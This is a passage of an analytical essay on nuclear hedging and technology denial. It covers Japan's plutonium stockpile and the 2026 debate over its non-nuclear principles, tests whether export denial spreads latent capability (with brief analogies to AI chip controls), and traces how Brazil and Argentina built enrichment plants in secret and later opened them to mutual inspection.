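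The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as one significant quantity, so the plutonium inside Japan amounts to more than 1,200 of them. Japan could not turn all of it into weapons quickly, because most of it is mixed with uranium and more than a quarter is already in finished fuel assemblies. About a third consists of isotopes that do not fission readily in a reactor, which makes the material less suitable for weapons than military plutonium, though still usable. But even a small fraction of Japan's stock would be enough for an arsenal. No other state without nuclear weapons holds nearly as much. Germany, Belgium and Switzerland report under the same international guidelines, and each had less than 50 kilograms in every category at the end of 2024.

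Japan's record on inspection is as good as a state's can be. It accepts the IAEA's standard safeguards and an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access. In June 2026 the agency reported no sign of diversion or undeclared activity and concluded that all of the country's nuclear material had remained in peaceful use during the previous year. The Cabinet Office also publishes more about Japan's plutonium than the international guidelines require. Matsukubo complains in *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory*, an article for a Japanese citizens' group, that officials began to publish less detail with the figures for the end of 2022, which combined the holdings of the two main operators. The change makes the stockpile harder for the public to follow but does not restrict the inspectors.

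Capacity beyond economic need is the strongest part of the case against Japan. The government has long promised to hold no plutonium without a specific purpose, and in 2018 it adopted a policy of reducing the stockpile. In March 2026 the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) published forecasts that are hard to reconcile with either commitment. The stockpile would fall to 43.7 tonnes by March 2027, then rise to as much as 45 tonnes by March 2029 as Rokkasho starts up. Only the Takahama power station had firm plans to burn plutonium in those years. It expected to use 0.7 tonnes in each of fiscal 2026 and 2027, and none in 2028. At full capacity Rokkasho would separate about ten times as much plutonium each year as Takahama plans to burn in fiscal 2026. The commission asked the companies to keep the stockpile to the necessary minimum, and explained that fuel made from Rokkasho's plutonium would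 take about four years to reach a reactor.

However, the surplus is too large to be good evidence of hedging. A government that wanted a weapons option would need perhaps a few hundred kilograms of plutonium, and Japan has had many times that amount on its own territory for decades, so Rokkasho would add almost nothing to the option. A government that considered the plant essential to national security would also be unlikely to tolerate nearly thirty years of delay.

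### Secret studies and public hints

Japanese officials have considered nuclear weapons. Albessard lists studies from 1968, 1970 and 1995, whose existence became public in the 1990s. All found that the costs and constraints outweighed the benefits, and none recommended a weapons programme. Other states have commissioned similar studies without becoming hedgers, and a government would need to examine the option before it could responsibly reject it.

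A Foreign Ministry planning paper of 1969 is stronger evidence of hedging. It proposed that Japan should do without nuclear weapons for the time being, whether or not it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while keeping the economic and technical potential to make them and preventing other countries from interfering with that potential. This is very close to Levite's definition of hedging. But the paper came from officials planning future policy, and it is not evidence that any cabinet adopted the idea. It also came thirteen years after the government had committed itself to plutonium, so it cannot explain that commitment.

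Politicians have said similar things in public. Albessard notes that prominent conservatives, including prime ministers from Nobusuke Kishi in the 1950s to Shinzo Abe, have asserted that Japan could make nuclear weapons. According to Shaw, Satoshi Morimoto used the phrase "latent deterrent" while serving as defence minister. In 2011 Shigeru Ishiba, a former defence minister who later became prime minister, argued for keeping Japan's reactors because they would let it produce a warhead in a short time.

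Narang treats such remarks as evidence of insurance hedging and Japan as the leading example. Whenever Japan's security has worsened, its leaders have hinted at acquiring nuclear weapons, and the United States has responded by reaffirming its promise to defend Japan, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Samuels and Schoff call Japan's position "hedged dependence" on American protection. In *Friendly Proliferation and the Future of the Japan-US Alliance*, Montgomery and Yoshihara (2026) quote a study that credits Japan with "a quasi nuclear-hedging strategy", which it could leave unused because of American protection.

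Albessard accepts that the remarks may be signals to an ally and to adversaries but warns against reading too much into them, because nobody can prove that the highest levels of government ever coordinated a strategy of latency. The paper also lists reasons why the option is less ready than outsiders suppose. Japan has not fully mastered detonation, the metallurgy of a bomb or the miniaturisation of a warhead, and a 1955 law restricts atomic energy to peaceful purposes. China, North Korea or Russia would probably notice a weapons programme before it produced anything, which would leave Japan more exposed than before. Under Narang's theory, an insurance hedger should be trying to shorten the time it needs to build a bomb, and work on the missing skills would shorten it most. Japan may have decided to leave that work until it needs a weapon, but this is hard to distinguish from not hedging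 at all.

### The energy explanation

Energy and waste policy can explain most of what Japan has built. The government says that reprocessing reduces dependence on imported fuel, and its 2026 nuclear white paper linked this argument to the situation in the Middle East. The saving is modest. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission estimates that a tonne of spent fuel yields about 100 kilograms of mixed plutonium and uranium fuel and about 130 kilograms of fuel from recovered uranium, which together make up less than a quarter of the original amount.

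Spent fuel gives power companies and local governments a stronger reason to continue reprocessing. In June 2026 the Associated Press' *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (2026) reported that Japan was running out of space for spent fuel and had no viable plan for permanent disposal. As long as the official policy is to reprocess, spent fuel counts as a raw material, and power companies can send it to Rokkasho. The Nation's *890 Tons of TEPCO N-Fuel kept at Aomori reprocessing plant* puts the amount stored there at 2,968 tonnes, which nearly fills the plant's pools. Aomori, Rokkasho's prefecture, accepted the fuel on condition that it would not become a permanent dump. Under a 1998 agreement, the plant's owner must take measures that include removing the fuel if reprocessing becomes seriously impracticable. Cancelling Rokkasho could therefore send thousands of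 tonnes back to power stations that have little room for it, and some reactors might have to shut down. In 2012, after the Fukushima accident, the government proposed to phase out nuclear power. Aomori objected, and the government kept reprocessing even though it would eventually have had no reactors to use the product.

This explains better than hedging does why an uneconomic and much-delayed plant has survived. It also fits the timing, since Japan wanted plutonium for its reactors before it had a weapons option to preserve. But it does not explain the 1969 paper or the politicians' remarks. Most plausibly, Japan built its plutonium industry for energy reasons and kept it largely because of its spent fuel, while some officials and politicians valued the weapons option that came with it.

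Whether Japan is a hedger depends on the definition. Levite's definition includes states that only appear to keep an option open, and Japan's leaders have encouraged that appearance often enough for Japan to qualify. If hedging means deliberately building or keeping a capability to preserve that option, the evidence for Japan is suggestive but not conclusive.

### The debate in late 2026

The government of Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi plans to revise Japan's three main security documents by the end of 2026, and the revision has reopened discussion of nuclear weapons. Since 1967 Japan has had three non-nuclear principles: it will not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. Parliament adopted the principles as national policy in 1971 but has never made them law.

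In December 2025 an official who advised Takaichi on security caused an outcry by saying that Japan should have nuclear weapons. Takaichi reaffirmed Japan's three non-nuclear principles. In July 2026 the defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, called nuclear weapons a subject that Japan "cannot avoid" (Johnson, *Japan 'cannot avoid' nuclear weapons debate, defense chief Koizumi says*, *Japan Times*, 2026). Takaichi told parliament on 14 October that the government still upheld the principles but that there was "still room for discussion" about their wording in the new documents, according to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026), which drew on a Japanese newspaper.

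By November the government was considering keeping all three principles but adding an exception that would allow nuclear weapons to enter Japan in an emergency, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026). The idea comes from a statement that Katsuya Okada, then foreign minister, made to a parliamentary committee in 2010. Okada said that if Japan could not be kept safe without a temporary visit by an American ship carrying nuclear weapons, the government of the day would have to decide and answer to the public. The government was also considering removing a reference to the principles from the preamble to its arms export rules, a change that some members of the ruling party feared would look careless, according to Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026), which cites the *Asahi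 Shimbun*. In early December Kommersant still expected the new documents by the end of the year, according to its article *Беспринципная политика* (2026).

In an *Asahi Shimbun* poll in April, 75 per cent of respondents wanted to maintain the principles and 21 per cent to revise them. The pressures on the government come mainly from abroad. Montgomery and Yoshihara list the growing arsenals of North Korea and China, doubts about American reliability, which the war with Iran has increased, and the possibility that South Korea might build its own bomb.

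*Japan one step from crossing nuclear red line* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, treats the proposed changes as the latest sign of an old Japanese ambition to acquire nuclear weapons. Its historical evidence includes a 1952 newspaper report on a lawmaker's proposal for an institute to study them. One lawmaker's proposal is poor evidence of what a government wants more than seventy years later. The proposed exception would let American weapons into Japan under American control, but it would not shorten the time Japan needs to build its own. It could even weaken the motive for insurance hedging by making American protection more credible.

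Nuclear-powered submarines, which the two governing coalition parties are also discussing, are more closely tied to hedging. They would give the armed forces a use for reactor fuel, and the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection while it is powering a submarine. Inspections would then give a less clear picture of Japan's nuclear activities than they do now, whatever its reasons for wanting the submarines.

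## The argument that exclusion spreads capability, premise by premise

Japan built its plutonium industry with help from foreign suppliers, so its history is poor evidence of what states do when suppliers refuse them. The exclusion argument is about the states that suppliers do refuse, and it rests on five separate premises:

1. Denial makes a state want its own capability more than it otherwise would.
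2. The state can build what suppliers withheld, at a price it will pay.
3. It stops short of the threshold, where the regime does not punish it.
4. More capability then exists than under the baseline, which is what would have happened under a different policy.
5. Latent capability carries much of the danger that the regime meant to prevent.

The conclusion depends on all five premises, but a premise could fail in a way that makes the result worse than the argument predicts, for example if denied states go on to cross the threshold.

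### Wanting the capability

A refusal takes away the cheap option of buying and warns a government that other supplies may stop too. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that this possibility alone was enough to make Europe build Galileo and China build BeiDou, although much of Europe was allied with Washington. Both probably had other reasons to want their own satellites, such as industrial policy, so the example does not show how much the fear of denial added.

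Pressure might also backfire by frightening its target. In *The Right Tool for the Job*, Petrovics (2021) argues that a sanction or threat makes a weapons programme more burdensome but also shows that the sender is hostile, which gives the target more reason to want a bomb. Petrovics studied states that were already seeking weapons between 1945 and 2012, and found that coercion was more likely than lasting cooperation to speed up their programmes. Because these states already wanted weapons, the data can show only that pressure strengthened their ambition, not that it created it.

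Suppliers refuse governments they already suspect, so denied states would have more indigenous programmes than other states even if the refusals had no effect. India is a test case because the main suppliers organised against it only after it had exploded a device. Supplying nuclear technology can also create demand for weapons, a possibility that Sagan urged scholars to study. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, thinks the link between nuclear power and weapons is overstated, but accepts that a nuclear industry might lobby for a bomb to increase its own budget or prestige.

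The best evidence would come from a refusal unrelated to the buyer's conduct, such as a new law in the supplier's country that cut off every customer. If governments that had planned to import then started their own programmes, and recorded in internal papers that the refusal was the reason, denial would have raised demand. A programme whose budget and timetable predate the refusal would count against the premise.

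### Building it

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly every state could build a basic centrifuge of the kind developed in the 1960s without foreign help or export-controlled materials. Kemp relies on the history of centrifuge work in twenty countries and on declassified American and British studies. Yet most countries that pursued centrifuges failed, according to *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*. These findings may be compatible, since a country with the technical ability to build a centrifuge can still fail if its programme is badly run or half-hearted. But such failures count against the exclusion argument whatever their cause, and anyone who starts from a list of latent states will miss them because the list includes only successes.

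A state that obtains a technology may also be unable to use it. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of the Western allies' Cold War export controls, concludes that the Soviet Union fell behind because its economy could not absorb, spread or commercialise the technologies it did obtain. The study finds that Chinese firms today are absorbing banned technologies and innovating with them. If that is right, the same controls can be much less effective against a state that can use the technology it obtains.

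In AI, the technology being withheld also keeps changing. Newer models soon surpass a frontier model, whereas a nuclear bomb of 1945 design is still a nuclear bomb. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, better methods alone halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a determined state can always build a model as capable as last year's best. That is enough for a government that wants a particular ability, but not for one that wants to match the leaders.

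Argentina and Brazil enriched uranium despite their suppliers' restrictions, so they are test cases for whether states of moderate means can do this at a tolerable cost. If a successful programme depended on smuggled parts, however, its success may show only that suppliers enforced their restrictions badly.

### Stopping short of the threshold

In 2004 the IAEA's ElBaradei said of clever governments, "you don't need to develop a weapon, you just develop that capability" (quoted by Fuhrmann in War on the Rocks). By this logic, a state gets some of the benefits of a weapon while avoiding the penalties. Arming is also hard to undo, since South Africa is the only state that has dismantled bombs it built itself. Whitlark and Mehta (2019) point out in *Hedging Our Bets* that far fewer states have built weapons than have had latent capability.

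But some states do not stop at latent capability. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* distinguishes restrained programmes from unrestrained ones, whose leaders have already decided to arm and regard latency only as a stage on the way to weapons. Outsiders may be unable to tell the two apart for years. The clearest test is Pakistan, which went on to build weapons after the United States opposed the sale of a reprocessing plant to it in the 1970s.

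The regime's strongest members also punish states well below the threshold. In the 1970s, South Korea tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France, ostensibly for civilian use. The treaty allowed the plant, but the United States opposed it, and the American ambassador urged Washington to make clear that the whole security relationship was at stake. A government has less reason to stop at latency if it expects to be punished there anyway. Miller (2019) similarly argues that sanctions relief must be prompt and meaningful once a state accepts a bargain.

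Confirming this premise would require finding governments that had the plants, faced serious crises, still declined to arm, and recorded the expected penalties as a reason. If a government decided to arm before its first plant was working, that would show latency was never its goal.

### More capability than what?

The fourth premise compares denial with another policy, and whether it is true depends on which one. One alternative is open access, under which suppliers sell whatever customers will pay for. Another is conditional access, under which suppliers sell reactors and fuel to states that accept inspection and give up enrichment and reprocessing.

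Imagine ten states, A to J, that want nuclear power and have no plants of their own.

| Policy | What happens | States with latent capability |
|---|---|---|
| Open access | A, B, C, D, E and F buy enrichment plants | 6 |
| Conditional access | G breaks its promise and builds a plant | 1 |
| Denial | A, B, C and D try to build plants; C and D fail | 2 |

Denial leaves four fewer latent states than open access but one more than conditional access. Under either comparison, officials in A and B could truthfully say that they built their plants because suppliers refused to sell, and historians who read the archives would agree. But under open access A and B would have become latent anyway, by buying plants. A national history can therefore show that denial provoked a programme without showing that denial increased the number of latent states.

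Selection effects also distort such comparisons. Suppose suppliers refuse only A, B, C and D, which they suspect, and sell on conditions to the other six. A and B become latent, as does one of the six supplied states, so denial appears to triple the risk. The figures would be the same if A and B had decided to build plants long before anyone refused them.

Denial's successes are also hard to see. Under denial, E and F never start a programme, so they leave no abandoned plant or cancelled budget for a researcher to find. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-9*, a set of reviews of Miller's book on American non-proliferation policy, argues similarly that leaders anticipate sanctions when deciding whether to pursue a bomb, so the cases where sanctions work best may never appear in the record. Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers, reads the book as implying that the world would otherwise have far more than nine nuclear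 powers.

In practice, suppliers have spread a good deal of capability through sales, as Japan shows. Miller replies that sales also make surveillance easier and give suppliers leverage. Intelligence agencies can watch imports, reactors and known scientists. When he wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, so most relied on foreign supplies that could be cut off. States that avoid this route can be harder to monitor. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and judged that a bomb by the 1990s would depend critically on a foreign reactor. Iraq then acquired enrichment technology largely unnoticed.

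Counting states therefore isn't enough. If each uninspected plant built by A and B were three times as dangerous as an inspected plant bought abroad, the two plants under denial would be as dangerous as the six under open access. States outside the regime can also become suppliers. Braun and Chyba call this "second-tier proliferation" and trace overlapping secret trade in nuclear and missile technology among countries including Pakistan, North Korea, Iran and Libya.

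The choice of baseline matters as much for chips. *The Economics of Compute Export Controls*, a forum post, cites an estimate that the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI compute from 2026 production as China if it exported no chips, and as little as 1.2 times as much if it sold one advanced chip, the H200, without restriction. This estimate compares refusal with open access and leaves out the effect of refusal on Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, which the post says remains largely unquantified. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) instead proposes conditional access, in which countries that join the regime would continue to receive advanced chips. It concedes that even this regime would encourage smuggling, methods that need less compute, and domestic chip industries.

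Conditional access is a realistic alternative to denial only where suppliers can agree on common conditions. CISSM's *Strategic Trade Controls and Emerging Tech* (2023), from a research centre at the University of Maryland, describes how the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, especially to their own allies, even as they competed with each other. Testing the premise requires comparing similar states under different policies that governments could actually have chosen, including states that never tried to develop the capability.

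### The danger of latency

Latent capability might be dangerous even if nobody builds a bomb. Two rivals that could arm quickly may each fear that the other will do so first. The strategist Herman Kahn called the resulting race a "mobilization war", and Waltz also expected latent states to hurry to arm. A rival may prefer to attack before the race begins. Mehta and Whitlark, in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, conclude from data on many states that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". This conflicts with Fuhrmann and Tkach's finding that latent states face fewer disputes. Latent states can also coerce others. Volpe (2023), in *Leveraging Latency*, finds that some used the threat of a bomb to extract concessions from superpowers, but many others tried and failed.

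The argument that latency calms relations goes back at least to Jonathan Schell, an American disarmament advocate who proposed in 1984 that the nuclear powers dismantle their warheads but keep the ability to rebuild them. An aggressor would still have to fear a nuclear reply, while the risk of war by accident or miscalculation would fall. Ford, though unenthusiastic about latency, also allows that countries close to having a weapon seem to gain some deterrence. And a regime meant to prevent nuclear arsenals has achieved much of its purpose if excluded states stop at enrichment plants, even if those plants make their neighbours nervous.

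Attacks, sanctions or rival programmes that began in response to latent capability itself would support the premise. Iran is the most important test, though its rivals also had other disputes with it. Neighbouring states that had latent capability for decades without racing to arm would count against the premise.

### The value of delay

Even if the critics are right that denial never stops anyone, it can shorten the time states spend latent. In the example, suppose the six states that would have bought plants in year 5 instead build their own by year 15. After thirty years all six are latent under either policy, but open access has produced 150 state-years of latency (six states for 25 years each) and denial only 90. If a dangerous crisis is equally likely in any year, denial has removed two-fifths of the occasions on which one could involve a latent state. Delay also changes the earlier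 comparison with conditional access. Two states that succeed in year 15 account for 30 state-years, barely more than the 25 from one state that succeeds in year 5.

The years gained are worth more if someone uses them. A hostile government may fall or a border dispute may end before the plant is ready. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) discusses what could improve while states hold back AI development by agreement, including safety research and society's ability to withstand cyberattacks and economic upheaval. Time gained through denial could serve the same purposes.

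Evidence from the Cold War is mixed. Takshashila Institution's *Technology Denial Regimes* (2026) recounts how nine machines, sold for $17 million despite Western controls, helped make Soviet submarines twenty times quieter. The US Department of Defense estimated that compensating would cost $30 billion, a rough indication of the controls' value while they held. But *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a review of historical studies that found no substantial evidence that the controls much affected Soviet technology as a whole. A narrow denial of something the target cannot easily replace may delay it longer than a broad one.

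The time gained by delaying AI development may quickly lose its value. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in which a leading country and a follower both stop advancing their AI while their stocks of compute continue to grow. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen position. After one year of full compliance it would need 8.61 months, and after two years 5.74. A similar problem arises if a state is denied technology but keeps accumulating its own chips.

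Delay can also leave suppliers worse off. A state that succeeds after fifteen years has its own engineers and factories, so no supplier can pressure it by threatening to stop deliveries. Denial is therefore most useful when the state's reasons for wanting the technology are likely to fade or when others can use the time to prepare, and least useful when the refusal sustains those reasons.

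## Brazil and Argentina: enrichment built outside the treaty, then opened to inspection

Brazil and Argentina refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s because it put them permanently in the lower of its two classes. Argentina's ambassador to the United Nations, José María Ruda, called it the "disarmament of the disarmed", according to *Perspectives on the Evolving Nuclear Order*. Both governments wanted the complete nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mining through enrichment to reprocessing, and counted on foreign help to get it. When suppliers became more restrictive in the 1970s, the military rulers of both countries began secret enrichment programmes, both of which produced working plants. By 1998 their civilian successors had opened all their plants to inspection and joined the treaty.

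### Brazil's agreement with West Germany

Brazilian officials wanted nuclear technology long before the refusals of the 1970s. Patti's *Origins and Evolution of the Brazilian Nuclear Program (1947-2011)* uses Brazilian archives to trace the ambition to 1947, when Admiral Álvaro Alberto proposed a national programme. In the early 1950s Brazil bought centrifuges from West Germany despite strong American opposition. In 1967 the military government planned to master every step of making nuclear fuel, and decided to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty only if it kept the right to peaceful nuclear explosions. Engineers then hoped to use such explosions to dig canals and harbours, but the same devices could also be used as bombs.

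The 1973 oil crisis and an American revision of fuel contracts in July 1974 made the plan more urgent. The United States was reluctant to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology, so Brazil turned to West Germany, which agreed in June 1975 to provide at least eight reactors and the whole fuel cycle, all under IAEA inspection. Perosa Junior, in *A política estadunidense de não proliferação nuclear e o governo Geisel*, describes how the Ford administration moved from leniency to confrontation after India's 1974 test, and how Brazil's generals took this as interference.

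The enrichment technology Brazil received was disappointing. West Germany withheld the centrifuge, saying it belonged to the European consortium Urenco, and supplied the jet nozzle, which nobody had yet proved on an industrial scale. In this method, operators mix uranium gas with a large amount of hydrogen or helium and force the mixture round a tight curve, so that the heavier atoms drift outwards. Pumping and cooling the extra gas takes a lot of electricity. Dalaqua, who studies centrifuges in Brazilian nuclear policy, cites an official commission's figure of $280 million for the jet-nozzle plant.

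Pressure from the Carter administration and a financial crisis at home led Brazil to give up the reprocessing plant. West Germany declined to transfer the process for making uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in enrichment plants. Britain and France would sell it only if Brazil accepted full-scope safeguards, meaning inspection of all its nuclear activities, including any plants it built for itself.

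The secret programme began as an effort to fill this gap. According to a National Security Council paper of June 1979, the government would develop the process at home, outside international inspection, because foreign suppliers would not provide it on acceptable terms. The national nuclear energy commission coordinated the work, while the army, navy and air force ran their own laboratories. The programme soon grew to include enrichment, and the navy developed the centrifuges. In September 1987 President José Sarney announced that Brazil could enrich uranium.

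The 1979 paper is unusually good evidence for the first premise of the exclusion argument, because officials recorded at the time, in secret, that a refusal was the reason for a programme. But it supports a narrower claim than the argument needs. Brazil had planned to acquire enrichment since at least 1967, and two suppliers would have sold it the missing process if it had accepted inspection. Denial, together with Brazil's refusal to accept the conditions, mainly affected how Brazil pursued enrichment, leading it to build its plants at home and hide them.

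If West Germany had carried out the 1975 agreement in full, Brazil would have had both enrichment and reprocessing plants under IAEA inspection. Instead it had no reprocessing plant, a jet-nozzle project that failed to achieve its purpose, and a small centrifuge programme closed to inspectors. Denying Brazil the technology probably left it with less capability than open access would have, but what it did develop was harder to monitor.

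Brazil's enrichment programme relied partly on foreign help. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler, 2015), which combines declassified documents with a joint interview of former Brazilian and Argentine officials, reports that Brazil obtained centrifuge parts and blueprints in Europe and small amounts of highly enriched uranium from China. Much of the money came from exchanging uranium concentrate for Iraqi oil. Brazil shows that a state of moderate means can build centrifuges despite being denied the technology, but export controls were leaky at the time. Brazil took about eight years, which is average for a pilot centrifuge plant.

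### Argentina after the American fuel stopped

Argentina needed enriched uranium less than Brazil did. Its power reactors ran on natural uranium, and only its small research reactors used enriched fuel, which the United States supplied. In 1978 the US Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which barred exports of nuclear fuel and reactors to non-nuclear-weapon states that refused full-scope safeguards. Argentina refused, and the Carter administration stopped supplying the fuel.

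Argentina's secret work on enrichment began at about the same time. In March 1980 Vice Admiral Carlos Castro Madero, who headed its nuclear energy commission, told the American envoy Gerard Smith that denying technology to developing countries had been counterproductive. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Smith agreed that denial could not succeed without political initiatives, but asked whether the United States should sell Pakistan better centrifuges to prove itself a reliable supplier. Castro Madero also complained that Washington wanted further guarantees although Argentina had officially stated the previous September that all its facilities were under safeguards. By then Argentina was secretly researching enrichment and building a reprocessing plant that it did not intend to open to inspectors. The statement may have been literally true, since neither project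 had a working plant, but it shows why a supplier might want further guarantees.

On 18 November 1983, three weeks before an elected government took office, Castro Madero announced that a plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia, had enriched uranium. The plant used gaseous diffusion, in which pumps push uranium gas through porous barriers that the lighter atoms pass slightly more easily. He called the project a legitimate response to the American cut-off. The planned capacity was up to 20,000 separative work units a year, in theory enough for about four bombs, although Argentina said it would enrich only to 20 per cent.

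The 1978 law is a fairly good test of whether denial creates demand, because Congress did not single out Argentina. The timing fits the argument that exclusion led Argentina to enrich uranium, and so does the fact that its power reactors did not need enriched uranium. But the law did not cut off customers that accepted full inspection, and CIA's *Implications of Argentina's Uranium Enrichment Capability* (1983) says Argentina had made clear for many years that it wanted a complete fuel cycle outside safeguards. The cut-off probably explains only why Argentina added enrichment to a plan it already had.

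Argentina's achievement was also smaller than the announcement suggested. President Reynaldo Bignone assured Brazil that Argentina had received no foreign help, but the CIA inferred from Castro Madero's remarks that it had imported some of the equipment. Two years later the agency did not expect significant quantities of enriched uranium before the late 1980s, and the plant stopped in 1989.

### Weapons, autonomy and prestige

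Most of the evidence suggests that neither government decided to build a weapon. In *Argentina* (September 1985), the CIA judged that prestige had driven the Argentine programme more than energy or weapons. Argentina had plenty of oil and undeveloped hydroelectric power, so energy was a weak reason for the expense. The agency had no evidence that the government intended to build a bomb, but it thought that important groups supported the programme partly for the weapons option. After Britain won the 1982 Falklands war, American intelligence agencies had described Argentina's military leaders as "emotionally" interested in that option but less able to pursue it. Mallea and colleagues confirm that Argentine officers discussed whether nuclear weapons could help win the islands.

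Spektor (2015) finds in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* that some Brazilian officers wanted an eventual weapons programme but never gained political support. The navy, which won the contest for money and authority, argued against weapons because it wanted reactors for submarines. Dalaqua argues that centrifuges became the core of an alliance between engineers and officials who used the idea of nuclear autonomy to justify their policies and budgets.

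Other evidence is harder to explain by a desire for autonomy alone. Patti quotes a top-secret paper of February 1985 that lists naval propulsion and "nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes" among the programme's aims. In August 1986 the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* revealed that the air force had drilled deep shafts at Cachimbo, in northern Brazil, apparently for nuclear tests. The government told Argentina that the shafts were for nuclear waste. As early as 1967 several ministers had defended the possible future use of nuclear energy for security.

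The milder account also relies heavily on the memories of officials with reputations to protect. Mallea and colleagues acknowledge that the participants tended to tell a smoother story than the documents show. Still, Doyle's *Nuclear Rapprochement in Argentina and Brazil*, a summary of a 1998 Los Alamos National Laboratory workshop, also reports little evidence that either country decided to build weapons.

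Hedging is better documented in Brazil than in Japan. Brazil's government approved work towards an explosive, and the country drilled a test shaft, which fuel independence does not require. The evidence for Argentina is weaker because it concerns what some officers wanted, though it is still compatible with hedging. Both countries stopped short of the threshold, as the exclusion argument predicts, but the documents suggest that a lack of strong reasons to arm mattered at least as much as fear of penalties, since neither saw the other as an urgent nuclear threat.

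The danger from their latent capability was also limited. After Argentina's announcement, Brazil's nuclear establishment stepped up its own work, and the CIA reported that officials in Brazil and Chile were using the news to argue for research outside safeguards. But Bignone had written to Brazil's president before the announcement, and a Brazilian diplomat who studied Pilcaniyeu concluded that it lacked the electricity to enrich much uranium. When the Cachimbo story broke, Argentine officials were bewildered but chose not to make an issue of it. The two rivals had already begun to settle their quarrels, so their calm is a poor guide to how hostile neighbours would react.

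### From secret plants to mutual inspection

Brazil and Argentina began cooperating on nuclear matters while both were under military rule. They had spent the 1970s in a bitter dispute over Brazil's Itaipu dam, upstream from Argentina on the Paraná River. They settled it in 1979, and in May 1980 Brazil's president, João Figueiredo, visited Buenos Aires and signed their first nuclear cooperation agreement. Paul Findley, an American congressman, had already proposed mutual inspection to both governments in 1977. Brazil dismissed the idea, but the Argentines were interested and returned to it repeatedly.

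Raúl Alfonsín took office as Argentina's elected president in December 1983, and Brazil's military rule ended in March 1985. That month Argentina formally proposed a system of mutual inspection. Sarney's government declined but agreed to a working group, and in November the two presidents declared that their nuclear programmes were purely peaceful. In July 1987 Alfonsín showed Sarney the enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, which inspectors had never examined. Two months later Sarney sent an envoy to tell Alfonsín that Brazil had succeeded in enriching uranium, before the news became public. Alfonsín toured the Brazilian centrifuge site at Iperó in April 1988, and Sarney visited Argentina's reprocessing plant at Ezeiza that November.

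The presidential visits ended the secrecy that had protected the programmes from outside control, and they helped Sarney assert authority over the armed forces. They were less rigorous than inspections because the hosts chose what to show and nobody measured any material. Brazil's 1988 constitution limited nuclear activity to peaceful purposes, and in 1989 the government merged the secret programme with the inspected civilian one. In September 1990 Sarney's successor, Fernando Collor, held a public ceremony to seal the Cachimbo shafts, and then told the United Nations that Brazil had given up peaceful nuclear explosions.

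Collor and Argentina's new president, Carlos Menem, agreed that November on a common system of accounting for nuclear material. In 1991 they created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to run it. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants, so the inspectors come from the country with the most to fear from a violation. In December 1991 the two states, ABACC and the IAEA signed a four-party agreement that added international inspection of all their nuclear material. It took effect in 1994. The Loop's *A plea from South America for diverse perspectives on nuclear politics* observes that the two states had accepted most of what the Non-Proliferation Treaty required before they joined it, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

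Denial contributed to this reversal in two opposite ways. Spektor argues that the two countries first cooperated to shield themselves from the regime, hoping that openness towards each other would let them avoid joining it. Resentment of American policy gave their scientists and diplomats a common cause. But isolation was also expensive. Both economies were in crisis, the US Congress was debating sanctions, and finance ministries feared that the nuclear programmes discouraged foreign investment. Menem and Collor had both won election on promises to control inflation. Without those costs they would have had less reason to accept international inspectors, although the armed forces' loss of power and the shortage of money would have constrained the programmes anyway.

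### What Brazil and Argentina kept

Neither country gave up enrichment. Argentina announced in 2006 that it would restart Pilcaniyeu, and President Cristina Fernández later called enrichment "a right that we should never have resigned", according to World Nuclear News' *Argentina celebrates enrichment plant reactivation*. Brazil built an industrial plant at Resende with the navy's centrifuges. In 2004 it refused to let IAEA inspectors see the machines, citing the risk of industrial espionage, but allowed somewhat more access later that year.

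Brazil and Argentina also refuse the additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider rights. Brazil objects that the nuclear powers have not disarmed, and it worries about protecting its industrial secrets. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to treat the four-party agreement as a provisional substitute for the protocol when members sell enrichment and reprocessing technology.

Brazil and Argentina gave up nuclear explosives by treaty, and inspectors check that promise, but neither gave up the capability that the United States had tried to keep from them. Their enrichment plants are now inspected and internationally accepted, which makes their latent capability safer but also more permanent. A Brazilian government that decided to seek nuclear weapons would start with trained engineers and its own centrifuges. In 2025 the mining and energy minister, Alexandre Silveira, called Brazil's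 uranium and command of the fuel cycle strategic assets and said using them for defence would require a change in the law, according to Army Recognition's *Brazilian minister does not rule out developing nuclear weapons*. His remarks were not government policy, but they show that some politicians still value the option.

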